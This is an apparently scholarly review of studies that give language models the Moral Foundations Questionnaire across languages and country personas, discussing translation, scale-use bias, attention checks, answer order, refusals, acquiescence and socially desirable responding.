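Chat models can answer the questionnaire as written. In *Whose morality do they speak?* (2025, first released in 2024), Aksoy gave the MFQ-2 to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 and Mistral NeMo in Arabic, Chinese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Russian and Spanish. Aksoy repeated the questions 100 times and compared the answers with the human data that Atari and colleagues had collected for the MFQ-2.

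The models' answers differed by language, most notably on care, loyalty and sanctity. According to a summary of the results by Haslett and colleagues, the models rated all three higher in Western languages such as English and French than in Eastern ones such as Chinese and Japanese. Aksoy concludes that some of the models adapt to different cultural contexts, while others have biases that come from the mix of languages in their training text.

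Human answers only partly support the idea of adaptation. Japanese participants gave low ratings on all six foundations of the MFQ-2, so the models' lower scores in Japanese are at least in the right direction. A lower care score in Chinese also fits the Chinese participants' middling ratings of care. But the models' loyalty scores fell in Chinese too, even though Chinese participants rated loyalty highly.

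Zewail and colleagues found that GPT models resemble Western populations, and that this resemblance goes with low sanctity ratings. Haslett and colleagues also object that if French or English prompts brought out Western values, they should have lowered sanctity ratings, but the ratings rose. They think a simpler explanation is that models reason less well about morality in languages with less training text.

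That explanation can't be complete, because Japanese people do give lower ratings. But matching the direction of the difference is a weak test, since a model that simply used lower numbers in Japanese would pass it even if it had no information about Japan.

### Language effects without cultural knowledge

A model's moral profile could differ between languages because the translations differ in meaning, because the model understands some languages less well, or because it uses the answer scale differently. Aksoy's 100 repetitions make chance an unlikely explanation for the differences, but they don't rule out these other explanations, because every repetition uses the same translation and is affected by the same weaknesses in the model.

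Translation matters because a statement or an answer label such as "extremely well" can become milder or stronger in another language. For *The immorality of too much money*, a study of people in 20 nations that used the MFQ-2, a professional service translated the questionnaire and independent bilingual researchers checked the result. Cronbach's alpha for care was 0.86 in Argentina and 0.88 in Belgium, so the translated care items still correlated with one another. Alpha can't reveal a shift in strength, however, because making all six items milder would barely change their correlations.

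Comparing a model with people who answered the same translation partly controls for the effects of translation. If the Arabic wording of an item is unusually strong, Arabic speakers will probably agree with it less too. So translation may explain why a model's Arabic and English scores differ, but it is a poor explanation for a gap between the model's Arabic scores and those of Arabic speakers.

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) has the best evidence that comprehension matters. It reports tests of 13 open-weight models, and the revised version includes Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. One of its datasets has moral dilemmas in six languages, along with judgments from speakers of each. A model that had learned local norms should match Hindi speakers' judgments in Hindi about as well as it matches English speakers' judgments in English. The table gives the weighted F1 score,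 which measures how well the models' judgments matched the majority's, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Language | Match with its own speakers |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

The dilemmas and judgments already existed in all six languages, so translation from English can't explain this ranking. On another dataset, labelled by Chinese annotators, the models agreed with the annotators slightly more in English than in Chinese, and most in Russian. Larger models weren't reliably better. The 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 did worse in Arabic and Hindi than some smaller versions.

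Some of the gap may come from how the models had to answer. They had to reason step by step and then give a verdict in a fixed format, and in one example in the paper, the Hindi reply contained no readable verdict. Speakers of some languages may also have disagreed more among themselves, which would make the majority judgment harder to predict.

Farid and colleagues also gave their models the MFQ. They describe differences between languages, including a sanctity score in Hindi that stands out from the scores for the other foundations, but they treat the results as supplementary because questionnaire answers can depend heavily on the prompt. They also note that the figure and its description still come from an earlier set of languages, so the Hindi result deserves little weight until they replace both.

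*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) has a design that could help locate such problems. It tests 13 models in English and Chinese, and varies the language of a dilemma separately from the language the model reasons in. If a model is given the same English dilemma twice and its verdict changes when it reasons in Chinese, the wording of the dilemma can't be responsible. Nobody seems to have tried this with the MFQ-2, although it would only require telling the model which language to reason in.

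### When the numbers themselves shift

A change in how a model uses the scale is easier to detect. Suppose a model answers the MFQ-2 in two languages, and in the second it moves every answer halfway towards 3, the midpoint.

| Foundation | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Equality | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Proportionality | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Loyalty | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Authority | 3.0 | 3.0 |
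| Sanctity | 2.4 | 2.7 |

In language B, the model seems to care less about suffering and more about sanctity, which a reader could mistake for a more traditional outlook. But the order and the relative spacing of the foundations are the same. Standardizing the answers shows this. Writing *x* for an answer, *m* for the respondent's average and *s* for the standard deviation of their answers,

*z* = (*x* − *m*) / *s*.

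Moving every answer halfway to the midpoint halves both *x* − *m* and *s*, so *z* doesn't change. Subtracting half a point from every answer also leaves *z* unchanged.

A habit of choosing lower numbers doesn't fully explain Aksoy's results, since it should have lowered scores on all six foundations, not mainly care, loyalty and sanctity. Still, raw scores make it hard to tell how much of each difference comes from the way models use the scale. Haslett and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing standardized answers. They gave the MFQ-2 to their 20 models in English and Chinese, 20 times in each condition.

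The models answered slightly more like people when they used those people's own language. The average cosine similarity between a model and a person was 0.207, and it was 0.017 higher when the model answered in that person's language. The difference between nationalities was much larger. The models were about 0.175 more similar to American participants than to Chinese participants, even when each group was compared with the answers in its own language.

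The effect of language also depended on where a model came from. Asking in people's own language raised the model's similarity to them by about 0.025 if they were from the model's country, and by 0.009 if they were from the other country. Chinese companies may train on more or better Chinese text, but they don't publish enough about their data for anyone to check. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) reports a similar result for Europe. Matching the survey language to the country mattered most for EuroLLM, a model trained mainly for European languages, where the correlation between a match and closeness to people's answers reached 0.37. Qwen's results were more even. The pattern also changed with the prompt and the method of choosing answers, so 0.37 is not a typical figure.

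### Looking for culture directly

Other psychological measures give a more encouraging result. PsyPost's *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly different* reports a study in which ChatGPT and Baidu's ERNIE gave more relationship-focused answers to Chinese prompts and more individualistic answers to English ones. MIT Sloan gives the example of a colleague's mistake, which one person might blame on the colleague and another on the workload or unclear instructions. The researchers had predicted the direction of the change from known cultural differences. Popular psychology also often describes this contrast between East and West, so the models may have learned it more easily than, for example, how Chinese people rate loyalty against care.

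Models' moral ratings can differ between languages even when the judgment shouldn't depend on local circumstances. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compares ratings in nine languages on 15 vignettes where the judgment should depend on a country's institutions and nine control vignettes where it shouldn't. If models had absorbed what life is like under corrupt or reliable institutions, their ratings should have differed more between languages on the first set, but they differed about as much on both.

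In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested newer models: GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In each prompt they named a society and asked how its people would rate everyday behaviour, so the models estimated other people's views instead of giving their own. Asking in the local language reduced the average error across 16 societies slightly, by between 0.02 and 0.11 points on a scale five points wide. It also made the models' estimates vary more between societies, though still less than people's ratings did.

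To find out whether this extra variation was accurate, Eriksson and colleagues asked the models about each of four societies in each of four languages. For two of the four models, but not the other two, the added differences between societies matched the survey better than the differences from English prompts did. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia had answered the same Arabic survey, so differences in translation could not affect the comparison between those two countries. None of the models reproduced the difference between them, in either Arabic or English.

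## Can models answer for people of a given country?

Naming a country in the prompt is more direct than translating the questionnaire, and it changes a model's answers. But models tend to make countries look more alike than they are. In a study of 48 countries, the models' errors were greatest for the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa.

A researcher can ask a model to estimate how the average Kenyan would answer an item, or tell the model that it is Kenyan and have it answer for itself. These tasks have different right answers. Suppose half of a country's people rate a statement 2 and the other half rate it 5. The correct estimate of the average is always 3.5, but a hundred simulated citizens should give about fifty 2s and fifty 5s. If the simulated citizens all answered 3 or 4, their average would be close to 3.5, but they would represent the population poorly.

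### Estimating the average person

Zewail and colleagues studied the first task in a March 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They had MFQ-2 answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries, which they weighted to better match each country's population by age and sex. They then asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would rate each of the 36 statements. Dolan puts the total at 103,680 answers. That is six full sets of 48 countries, 36 statements and ten repeats, so the team probably used more than one version or setting of some models.

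The models overestimated how strongly people in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia endorse moral values overall, and underestimated it for countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Among the individual foundations, they tended to rate care and authority too high for Western countries, and equality and sanctity too low for most countries, particularly less Westernized ones. The preprint, *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, reports that care was the most overestimated value and sanctity the most underestimated.

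The models overestimated Western values but were still more accurate about the West than about other regions. These can both be true if the overestimates for Western countries are smaller than the errors elsewhere. Mohammad Atari, who worked on both the MFQ-2 and this study, told IT Brief Australia that models get the United States, Belgium and Germany "mostly right".

Zewail and colleagues interpret the errors as stereotyping. People often overestimate the good qualities of groups like their own and underestimate those of other groups, and the researchers expected models trained mostly on Western text to do something similar. But a model whose answers didn't vary by country could make much the same errors, because real averages outside the West can be very high, as they are in Egypt. The table compares two imaginary models on two imaginary countries.

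| Country | Survey average | Model that ignores the country | Model that stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 3.3 | 3.6 (0.3 too high) | 3.7 (0.4 too high) |
| Non-Western | 4.1 | 3.6 (0.5 too low) | 3.4 (0.7 too low) |

Both models overestimate the Western country and underestimate the non-Western one by a larger amount, but only the second model rates Westerners as more moral. To tell the explanations apart, we would have to look at the estimates as well as the errors. Japan would be a good test because Japanese participants gave low ratings on all six foundations. A model that assigns every country roughly the same profile should overestimate Japan, while a model that underrates morality outside the West should not.

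Several other studies suggest that at least part of the problem is that models ignore differences between countries. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) also found that models tend to understate moral differences between countries. *GPT-4's One-Dimensional Mapping of Morality* (Strimling, Krueger and Karlsson, 2024) examined GPT-4's estimates of moral opinion on 18 issues in 63 countries. The estimates varied mainly along one dimension, and their accuracy depended on the type of issue. A single dimension can't describe countries that are alike on sanctity but differ on equality.

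Eriksson and colleagues found the same compression in models newer than GPT-4o, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, when they asked those models about everyday norms.

### Checks on the 48-country result

Zewail and colleagues repeated the test with Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro. Atari says that different AI systems, including Llama, can reproduce the same kinds of distortion.

The team also tested whether language explained the result. They surveyed 4,666 new participants, about 520 per country, in nine countries where English is not the main language. The participants answered in local languages, including Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and the models were prompted in the same languages. The models still underestimated the moral values of the non-Western populations. This agrees with the evidence that translating a questionnaire does little to bring a model's answers closer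 to those of people who speak the language.

The researchers repeated the test with a questionnaire based on Morality-as-Cooperation, a theory that divides morality into seven ways of cooperating, such as helping family, returning favours and being brave. Using data from 63 countries in 29 languages, they again found large errors for non-Western populations. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on the wording of the MFQ-2, but it could depend partly on how people use rating scales. If Nigerians tend to choose high numbers on any survey, a model that doesn't account for this will underestimate their scores on both questionnaires. That would still be a failure to predict survey answers, but a less serious one than misjudging what Nigerians value.

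The models may be more accurate for countries with a freer press, such as the Netherlands and Sweden. One possible reason is that people there publish more about what they think, which gives models more to learn from. But countries with a free press also tend to be richer and have more of their population online, and a correlation across 48 countries can't easily separate these influences.

Atari suggests that the errors come from cultural bias in the training text and from developers' efforts to make chatbots inoffensive, which often rely on Western raters. Comparing base models with their post-trained versions on the same 48 countries would help separate these two causes.

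The human data also have a weakness. The main survey was online, so its participants may be better educated and more in touch with the rest of the world than their compatriots. Weighting by age and sex doesn't correct for that. If such people are also more like Westerners in their moral views, the survey probably makes the models look more accurate about non-Western countries than they are.

These results don't show whether a person would have done better. People misjudge groups in their own country by a wide margin. When Graham and colleagues asked Americans to answer as a typical conservative would, the Americans rated the relevance of care at 2.46 on average, while conservatives themselves rated it at 3.43. An American guessing Moroccans' answers might be further off than GPT-4o. That wouldn't make GPT-4o a substitute for asking Moroccans, but it would matter to someone who could otherwise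 only guess.

### Answering as a citizen

Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, gave the second task to six open-weight models, small and large versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Each model answered the MFQ-2 as a person from each of the 19 countries in the main MFQ-2 study, 50 times per country, for a total of 5,700 questionnaires. The prompts contained little more than the task and the country.

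Münker concludes that the models flatten moral diversity and represent Western countries better than others. His own figures contradict the second conclusion. Averaged over the six models, the five African countries had a distance of 1.42 from the human data and the five European ones 1.57. The worst match by far was Japan, at 2.97, and Ireland was among the worst of the rest. (Münker calls these figures mean absolute differences, but some of them exceed 4, the largest difference possible on a scale from 1 to 5. They are therefore useful only for comparison with one another.)

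Which countries a model matched depended heavily on the model. The table shows three of the six models and seven of the 19 countries.

| Country | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 0.62 | 1.42 | 4.79 |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.95 | 0.91 | 4.68 |
| Nigeria | 0.86 | 0.89 | 3.74 |
| Belgium | 1.40 | 0.36 | 3.09 |
| Ireland | 2.51 | 0.66 | 3.32 |
| New Zealand | 2.28 | 0.93 | 2.00 |
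| Japan | 3.84 | 1.92 | 1.71 |

Of the 19 countries, Llama 3.1 8B matched people's answers best for Egypt and worst for Japan, and the reverse was true for Mistral 7B. Egyptians gave very high ratings and Japanese people very low ones, so the simplest explanation is that Llama usually gave high ratings and Mistral low ones, whichever country they were answering for. Qwen 2.5 7B did best on Belgium and worst on Japan and Egypt, which would be expected if it usually gave ratings near the middle.

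If this is right, a close match between a model's answers and Nigerians' answers is poor evidence that the model has learned anything about Nigerians. It also helps explain why Münker's results seem to conflict with those of Zewail and colleagues, whose models did worst in the regions where most of Münker's did well. A model that answers too high for everyone will match Egypt by accident, while one that underestimates scores everywhere outside the West will miss Egypt badly.

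The country persona had some effect on the models' answers. For each of the 36 statements, Münker tested whether answers differed more between country personas than between repeated runs of the same persona. At the usual 5% threshold, most of the results were significant for every model except Mistral 7B, although Münker describes most of them as non-significant. Mistral 7B's answers differed significantly between countries on two statements, the larger Mistral model's on 32, the two Qwen models' on 33 and 34, and Llama 3.1 8B's on 21. The larger Llama model's answers also differed on 21, although 13 of its statements couldn't be tested.

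These tests are weak evidence of whether the differences were large enough or in the right direction. A model that answers 3.9 as an Egyptian and 3.8 as a Japanese person in nearly every run will pass easily, even though the real difference is ten times as large. Loss of diversity makes the differences smaller. Llama 3.1 8B's averages for the 19 countries were close together, particularly on loyalty and authority, where the human averages vary widely.

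Larger models weren't reliably closer to people. The large Mistral model was much closer than the small one, but the large Llama and Qwen models were further away than their smaller versions. Münker suggests that models can't fully represent moral intuitions because they have no bodies and no experience of living anywhere. That may be true, but it applies equally to all six models, so it doesn't explain why their average distances ranged from 0.82 to 3.49.

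In a study of 107 countries and territories, naming the country brought models closer to survey answers for about 71% to 81% of them, according to *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025). In that paper's own tests, many older or smaller models had near-zero or negative correlations with people's moral judgments. More advanced instruction-tuned models did substantially better and were most accurate for Western countries.

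### Describing values instead of naming a country

When a prompt gives only a country's name, the model has to infer what people there are like. Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, instead described people directly, using ten traits from the World Values Survey, an international survey of social and moral attitudes. The traits included religiosity, national pride, trust in others and happiness. Each trait had a few levels, and combining them in every possible way gave 93,312 descriptions. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20B turned each description into a character with a name, a job, a plausible country and a short biography, then answered the MFQ-2 as that character.

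Loyalty, authority and sanctity scores varied clearly with the characters' traits, while care and equality scores hardly varied. National pride best predicted a character's loyalty score, and religiosity best predicted its sanctity score. Authority scores depended on five traits, including views on child-rearing and gender equality.

Greco and colleagues see this as consistent with the theory, since the binding foundations have more to do with tradition and group life. But real countries do differ on care, which Egyptians rate much higher than Japanese people do. Part of that difference may come from how people in the two countries use the scale, but a simulation of their survey answers should reproduce the difference either way. Some of the variation in the binding scores also comes directly from the character descriptions. A character described as very proud of his country will naturally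 agree that everyone should defend it.

The study has no human MFQ-2 data to compare with the characters' scores. Greco and colleagues instead had Gemini 3 Pro rate how strongly each level of each trait relates to each foundation, and looked for the traits whose ratings best predicted the scores. Anthropologists reviewed Gemini's ratings, which makes them more credible. Still, agreement between the ratings and the scores mainly shows that two models associate religion with sanctity. People's answers support that association, but the study doesn't test whether its strength is realistic. The most predictive traits also changed when Greco and colleagues repeated the analysis with a Qwen model and a Llama model.

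The researchers did use human data in another test, in which the characters answered 36 questions from the World Values Survey. They grouped the characters by continent, education and whether they lived in a city, then compared each group's spread of answers with that of real people. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match, the average was 0.79. The largest group, university-educated Europeans in cities, closely matched people on 53% of the questions, compared with 67% for the equivalent Asian group and 69% for the North American one, so Western groups did not consistently match better. But a continent is a very broad category, and 0.79 is hard to judge without knowing the score from using the same set of answers for every group.

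Simulating a country with personas like these also requires data about its people, which naming the country was supposed to make unnecessary. Greco and colleagues gave every combination of traits equal weight, so their 93,312 characters don't represent any real population. To simulate Morocco, a researcher would need survey data on how many Moroccans are religious, trusting or proud of their country, and in what combinations.

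### The Norwegian persona

The most encouraging result for a single country comes from Andersen and Dichas, who gave their models a short persona in Norwegian before each item of the original MFQ. The persona describes an adult picked at random from a Norwegian web panel, probably with slightly more education than average. This person grew up in a Nordic welfare state, has a moderate moral outlook typical of Norwegians, and answers honestly and attentively. The persona contains no scores and doesn't mention the foundations.

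All three models that passed the attention checks moved closer to the average of the 1,282 Norwegian respondents. *D*² is a squared distance, so the table also gives the reduction in the unsquared distance, which is smaller.

| Model | *D*² without persona | *D*² with persona | Reduction in *D*² | Reduction in distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 3.65 | 2.05 | 44% | 25% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.26 | 2.37 | 62% | 38% |
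| Qwen3-8B | 11.59 | 2.69 | 77% | 52% |

The first two rows average the results for both orders of the answer scale. The third row uses only the low-to-high order, because Qwen3-8B failed the attention checks in the other order when it had no persona.

Whether these scores are good depends on the task. Real respondents have an average *D*² of 5, so Gemma, already at 3.65, needed no help to answer like one Norwegian. To represent the average Norwegian, a model should score 0, and all three are still some way off. A form with a 4 for every item has a *D*² of about 2.0, slightly better than any of the three, so a model could score 2 without knowing anything about Norway. With the persona, the models passed the attention checks in both orders, so they weren't answering 4 to every item.

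Another experiment by Andersen and Dichas supports the same point. They used activation steering, taking the difference between a model's internal activity on a sentence about loyalty and on one about betrayal, and adding it to the model's activity while it answered the questionnaire. Steering Gemma towards betrayal reduced its *D*² from 5.42 to 1.87 in the low-to-high order. The steering used no information about Norwegians, and Gemma still scored above them on all five foundations, including by 6.3 points out of 36 on sanctity. The sum of the absolute differences fell only from 23.1 to 19.2. *D*² dropped so much because Gemma's care and fairness scores had been unusually far above its binding scores, and the steering narrowed that gap.

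The persona may have worked in a similar way. The word "moderate" hints at how to answer, although Andersen and Dichas call the persona neutral. By default, Gemma scored well above the Norwegian averages on care and fairness, and Qwen3-14B did so on sanctity. If "moderate" led the models to avoid the ends of the scale, all of these scores would have moved closer to the averages. The researchers also wrote a plainer persona that mentions neither the welfare state nor a moderate outlook. Comparing the two would show how much those phrases contributed.

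The same hint could make a model's answers less accurate for other countries. Converted to a scale from 0 to 5, the Norwegian averages lie between 2.3 and 3.5, so moderate answers match them well. Egyptians' averages are close to the top of the scale on most foundations, so calling an Egyptian persona moderate might push a model's answers further from theirs.

Norway is also Western and rich, and has one of the freest presses in the world. In the other studies, estimates were better for countries with each of these traits, so the same models could succeed with the Norwegian persona but fail with a Moroccan one. Even for Norway, the evidence comes from a single sample, which Andersen and Dichas had in mind when they wrote the persona. They acknowledge that the improvement might be smaller with other Norwegians.

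The personas that named moral values had much larger effects. One described someone who cares above all about protecting the vulnerable and treating people fairly, and another described someone who puts community, tradition and loyalty first. Between these two personas, the average individualizing and binding scores changed by a combined 32.6 points for Gemma and by at least 20 for each Qwen model, out of a possible 60. These models can therefore produce very different profiles when the prompt says what to value, but when it names only a country, they have to supply that information themselves.

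A better test would use the same wording for every country and change only the country's name. Researchers could then compare each persona's answers with those of people from several countries, such as Norway, Sweden, Morocco and Japan. If the models have learned about particular countries, each persona's answers should usually be closest to those of its own country's people. If the Norwegian and Moroccan personas both answer most like Norwegians, the models are giving a moderate profile that happens to suit Norway. Researchers could already make this comparison for 19 countries using Münker's 5,700 questionnaires.

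## How much do wording, answer order and inattention change the scores?

Wording, answer order and inattention can change a model's scores enough to change which people it seems to resemble. Reversing the answer scale moved one model's care score by about as much as the gap between American liberals and conservatives. Other models gave answers that depended little on the questions, but still scored close to the Norwegian average.

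### Inattention

The MFQ checks attention with two items, one on math that should be rated low and one on doing good that should be rated high. Andersen and Dichas used a scale from 1 to 6 and counted 3 or lower on the first and 4 or higher on the second as a pass. Someone who gives the same answer to every item therefore fails one of the checks, while someone who answers at random passes both a quarter of the time.

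They calculated each model's chance of passing from its digit probabilities and required at least 92.2%, the pass rate of the Norwegian respondents. With the scale in its usual order, Gemma 4 E4B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B passed, while NorMistral-7B, NorMistral-11B and Qwen2.5-1.5B failed. Any threshold between 37.2% and 93.8% would have given the same results in the runs with single items, because no model's chance of passing fell in that range. Accepting only the most extreme answers would have been too strict, since only 33% of the Norwegians would have passed.

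The three models that failed still had foundation scores near the Norwegian averages. The two NorMistral models tended to write a little Norwegian prose instead of a number, so their scores came from digits they would rarely have generated. Qwen2.5-1.5B gave most items the same digit.

Such answers can look human because the average of many people lies near the middle of the scale. The Norwegian averages are between 3.3 and 4.5 per item. The table shows how far some forms with no moral content would be from the Norwegian average, calculated from the published means, standard deviations and correlations.

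| Answers | Score on every foundation | *D*² |
|---|---|---|
| All 3s | 18 | 7.6 |
| Equal probability for all six digits | 21 | 3.8 |
| All 4s | 24 | 2.0 |
| All 5s | 30 | 4.7 |

Gemma's main result was 3.65, so a model with no preference among the digits would seem almost as similar to people as the closest model that passed.

Personas provide a second way to detect inattention. Among the models that passed, scores changed by at least 20 points between the two personas that named moral values. NorMistral-7B's scores changed by 1.8 points and Qwen2.5-1.5B's by 0.4, so these two models gave nearly the same answers with either persona. NorMistral-11B's changed by about 11.5 points, which suggests that it was at least partly following the instructions.

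Two items are a weak test of attention, and some studies omit them. Costa and colleagues gave 15 assistants only the 30 scored items, so we can't tell from their data whether inattention contributed to an odd profile such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

### Answer order

On the usual Norwegian form, 1 means "not relevant" and 6 means "extremely relevant". Andersen and Dichas also ran a version with the labels reversed and subtracted each answer on that version from 7, so that an attentive respondent would get the same score on both. A model that answers 1 to the math item on both forms scores 1 on the usual form and 6 on the reversed one.

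Reversing the scale lowered Qwen3-8B's chance of passing the attention checks from 99% to about 30%. The model seems to have relied on the digits more than on their labels. Adding the Norwegian persona raised its chance on the reversed form to about 98%, so whether a model passes these checks can depend on the prompt.

Gemma and Qwen3-14B passed in both orders, but their scores changed too. Gemma's *D*² fell from 5.42 to 2.80 and Qwen3-14B's from 8.98 to 4.42. Gemma's published averages imply that its care score fell from 34.7 to 31.3 and its fairness score from 34.7 to 31.9. These drops equal about 0.57 and 0.47 points on the American form's scale, on which American liberals and conservatives differ by 0.55 points for care.

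Andersen and Dichas had no way to tell which order was more accurate, so they averaged the two profiles and measured the distance of the result. For two profiles *a* and *b*,

*D*² of the average profile = (*D*²ₐ + *D*²ᵦ) / 2 − *D*²ₐᵦ / 4,

where *D*²ₐᵦ is the squared distance between the two profiles. Gemma's figures are 5.42, 2.80 and 3.65, which makes the distance between its own two profiles about 1.8. Two Norwegians picked at random would differ by 10 on average. Reversing the scale therefore changed Gemma's profile much less than replacing one person with another would, but enough to halve its apparent distance from the population.

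Averaging removes the effect of order only if the bias is equally strong on both forms. Suppose a model tends to choose a digit half a point too low. An item that it should rate 4 gets 3.5 on the usual form and 4.5 on the reversed one, and the average is correct. If the bias affects only one form, half of it remains in the average. The correction also fails at the ends of the scale. An item that the model should rate 6 gets 5.5 on the usual form, but on the reversed form the correct digit is 1 and can't go lower, so the item gets 6 and the average is 5.75. Andersen and Dichas acknowledge the assumption of equal bias and don't claim that the average is closer to the truth than either run.

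Averaging scores across the two answer orders can also hide inattention. A model that always answers 1 scores 1 on every item in one order and 6 in the other. Its average is 3.5, which gives a respectable *D*² of 3.8. The researchers therefore averaged only the models that passed the attention checks in both orders.

The problem extends beyond these small models. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* measures how often 17 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept the same answer when the prompt changed. Consistency was acceptable when the researchers reworded the items or replaced a colon with a question mark, but it dropped sharply when they reversed the answer options. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B were especially inconsistent. Reversing a scale has little effect on people's answers, but Wasson and colleagues cite evidence that people's moral judgments shift with the order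 of the scenarios. They consider it unsettled whether models are more sensitive than people.

### Format and surrounding text

Giving a model the whole form makes it harder to tell order effects from a failure to give usable answers. When the scale was reversed, Gemma gave readable answers to 19 items, down from 27.

Changing a word or two at the end of the prompt can also affect the scores. Andersen and Dichas tried four endings and used Kendall's *W* to measure how well the resulting rankings of the five foundations agreed. *W* is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when they don't agree at all. It was 0.96 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.76 for NorMistral-7B. But both models failed the attention checks, so a steady ranking doesn't show that a model is responding to the content of the items. The scores themselves also changed, which makes small differences between studies hard to interpret.

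The order of two questionnaires can affect which answers are kept. For Claude 2.1, nearly all the answer sheets that Nunes and colleagues excluded came from runs that began with the vignettes, so 99 of the 158 remaining sheets had the MFQ first.

### Refusals and missing answers

Dropping a refused item can distort a model's score unless the model would have answered it much like the others. Ines, the invented respondent from the first section, had a mean of 2.00 on authority. If she had refused the one item she rated 0, the mean of the other five would have been 2.40, which is closer to the 2.75 of moderate Americans. Models are probably most likely to refuse to rate statements they would otherwise reject, so dropping refusals could make them look more conservative than they are.

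We can show the uncertainty by filling in the missing answer with the lowest and then the highest possible value, which puts Ines's authority score between 2.00 and 2.83. This 0.83-point range, from one missing answer out of six, is about as large as the difference between American liberals and conservatives on authority.

Refusals can also remove whole personas from a study. Costa and colleagues retried each failed answer, but if a model still gave no valid rating for an item, they dropped that persona from the model's results because they needed complete data to calculate susceptibility. Each persona answered 30 items ten times, so a single missing rating could remove up to 300 answers. The researchers dropped personas in only a few cases, but if models refuse most often when playing extreme personas, dropping those personas makes the models look less changeable.

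Smith-Vaniz and colleagues pressed Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer. This avoids missing answers but may produce ones the model wouldn't normally give, so studies that do this should also report how often the model refused before being pressed.

### Acquiescence

A habit of agreeing raises all five foundation scores, because agreeing with a scored MFQ item never lowers a score. The table shows the effect on Claude Haiku 4.5's default profile, using the same Project Implicit averages as before.

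| Points added to every item | Distance from liberals | Distance from conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 4.2 | 3.4 |

Adding one point makes a clearly liberal profile look closer to conservatives, although the gap between its individualizing and binding scores is still 1.7. For someone who scores exactly like the average liberal, adding about 0.7 points has the same effect.

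Comparing only the shapes of profiles removes most of this effect, but not all, because answers can't go above 5. GPT-4.1 already averages 4.25 on care and 4.55 on fairness. An extra point on every item would raise its binding scores more than its individualizing scores, and the gap between them would shrink from 3.1 to 2.7 or less.

It is uncertain whether models acquiesce, meaning that they tend to agree with a statement whatever it says. Acquiescence could explain the high scores that Smith-Vaniz and colleagues found on every foundation, but so could their prompt. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found no acquiescence bias in five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Braun took questions about legal texts with two possible answers, such as whether a clause is valid or void, and rephrased them as yes/no questions. Across 3,394 English questions, GPT-4o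 chose the second option 1,265 times in the original wording. When asked whether the first option was correct, it gave the equivalent answer, "no", 2,145 times.

Braun's counts fit a tendency to reject the suggested option better than they fit Braun's own conclusion, that models favour the word "no" whatever it means. When the question was "Do you disagree" with the first option, "no" meant accepting that option. GPT-4o chose it 2,129 times in the original version but only 1,476 times when that required answering "no". All five models shifted away from the first option in every reworded English version. Some of this shift may come from the original questions, which always listed that option first. Either way, the shift is the opposite of acquiescence. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish, and judging a contract is very different from rating a questionnaire item about chastity.

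*Probable but Not Valid* (2026) also cites earlier work in which models didn't show human-like acquiescence. High MFQ scores are therefore not enough to diagnose it, and a study has to test for it directly. The simplest test pairs each statement with its opposite. If *x* is agreement with the statement and *y* is agreement with its opposite, both from 0 to 5, then

corrected score = (*x* + 5 − *y*) / 2

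acquiescence = (*x* + *y*) / 2 − 2.5.

If a model gives 4 to the statement that chastity is an important virtue and 3 to the statement that it isn't, its corrected score is 3.0 and its acquiescence is 1.0. Pairing opposite statements this way works for the 15 agreement items. The relevance items would need more clearly irrelevant considerations, like the one about math.

### Familiarity with the questionnaire

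The MFQ, its scoring rules and its typical results are all public, so models can learn them in training. Han and colleagues tested this by asking models to fill in missing words and to recite whole items by their number on the form. Few models could recite the items. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproduced them almost perfectly when it answered, but it refused 97% of the requests, so this result comes from about three replies.

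When the models aimed for a particular MFQ score, they missed it by 0.68 points on average, whereas random answers would have missed by 2.17. They could do this just by recognizing what each item measures.

Han and colleagues measured what models can do on request, not how much familiarity with the questionnaire changes their default scores. The study of 17 models partly tested for this effect by using newly written versions of the items. The models' answers were acceptably consistent, which suggests that they don't depend heavily on the published wording. But a reworded chastity item is still about chastity, and a model trained on text about the theory could connect it with sanctity and conservatives.

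### Socially approved answers

A model may also give whichever answer sounds best, which is called socially desirable responding. Acquiescence raises the score on every foundation, but socially desirable responding would change the shape of the profile if some foundations sound better than others. Care and fairness are probably the safest to endorse, so a model that answers this way could look liberal. GPT-4o mini's maximum score of 5.00 on care may reflect this, because it implies full agreement that it can never be right to kill a human being, which many caring people would reject.

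The most direct evidence comes from personality questionnaires. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) gave 50 personas with known personalities to nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each persona answered once honestly and once with instructions to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, every model's scores on all five personality traits shifted in the socially desirable direction, by about as much as those of people given the same instructions.

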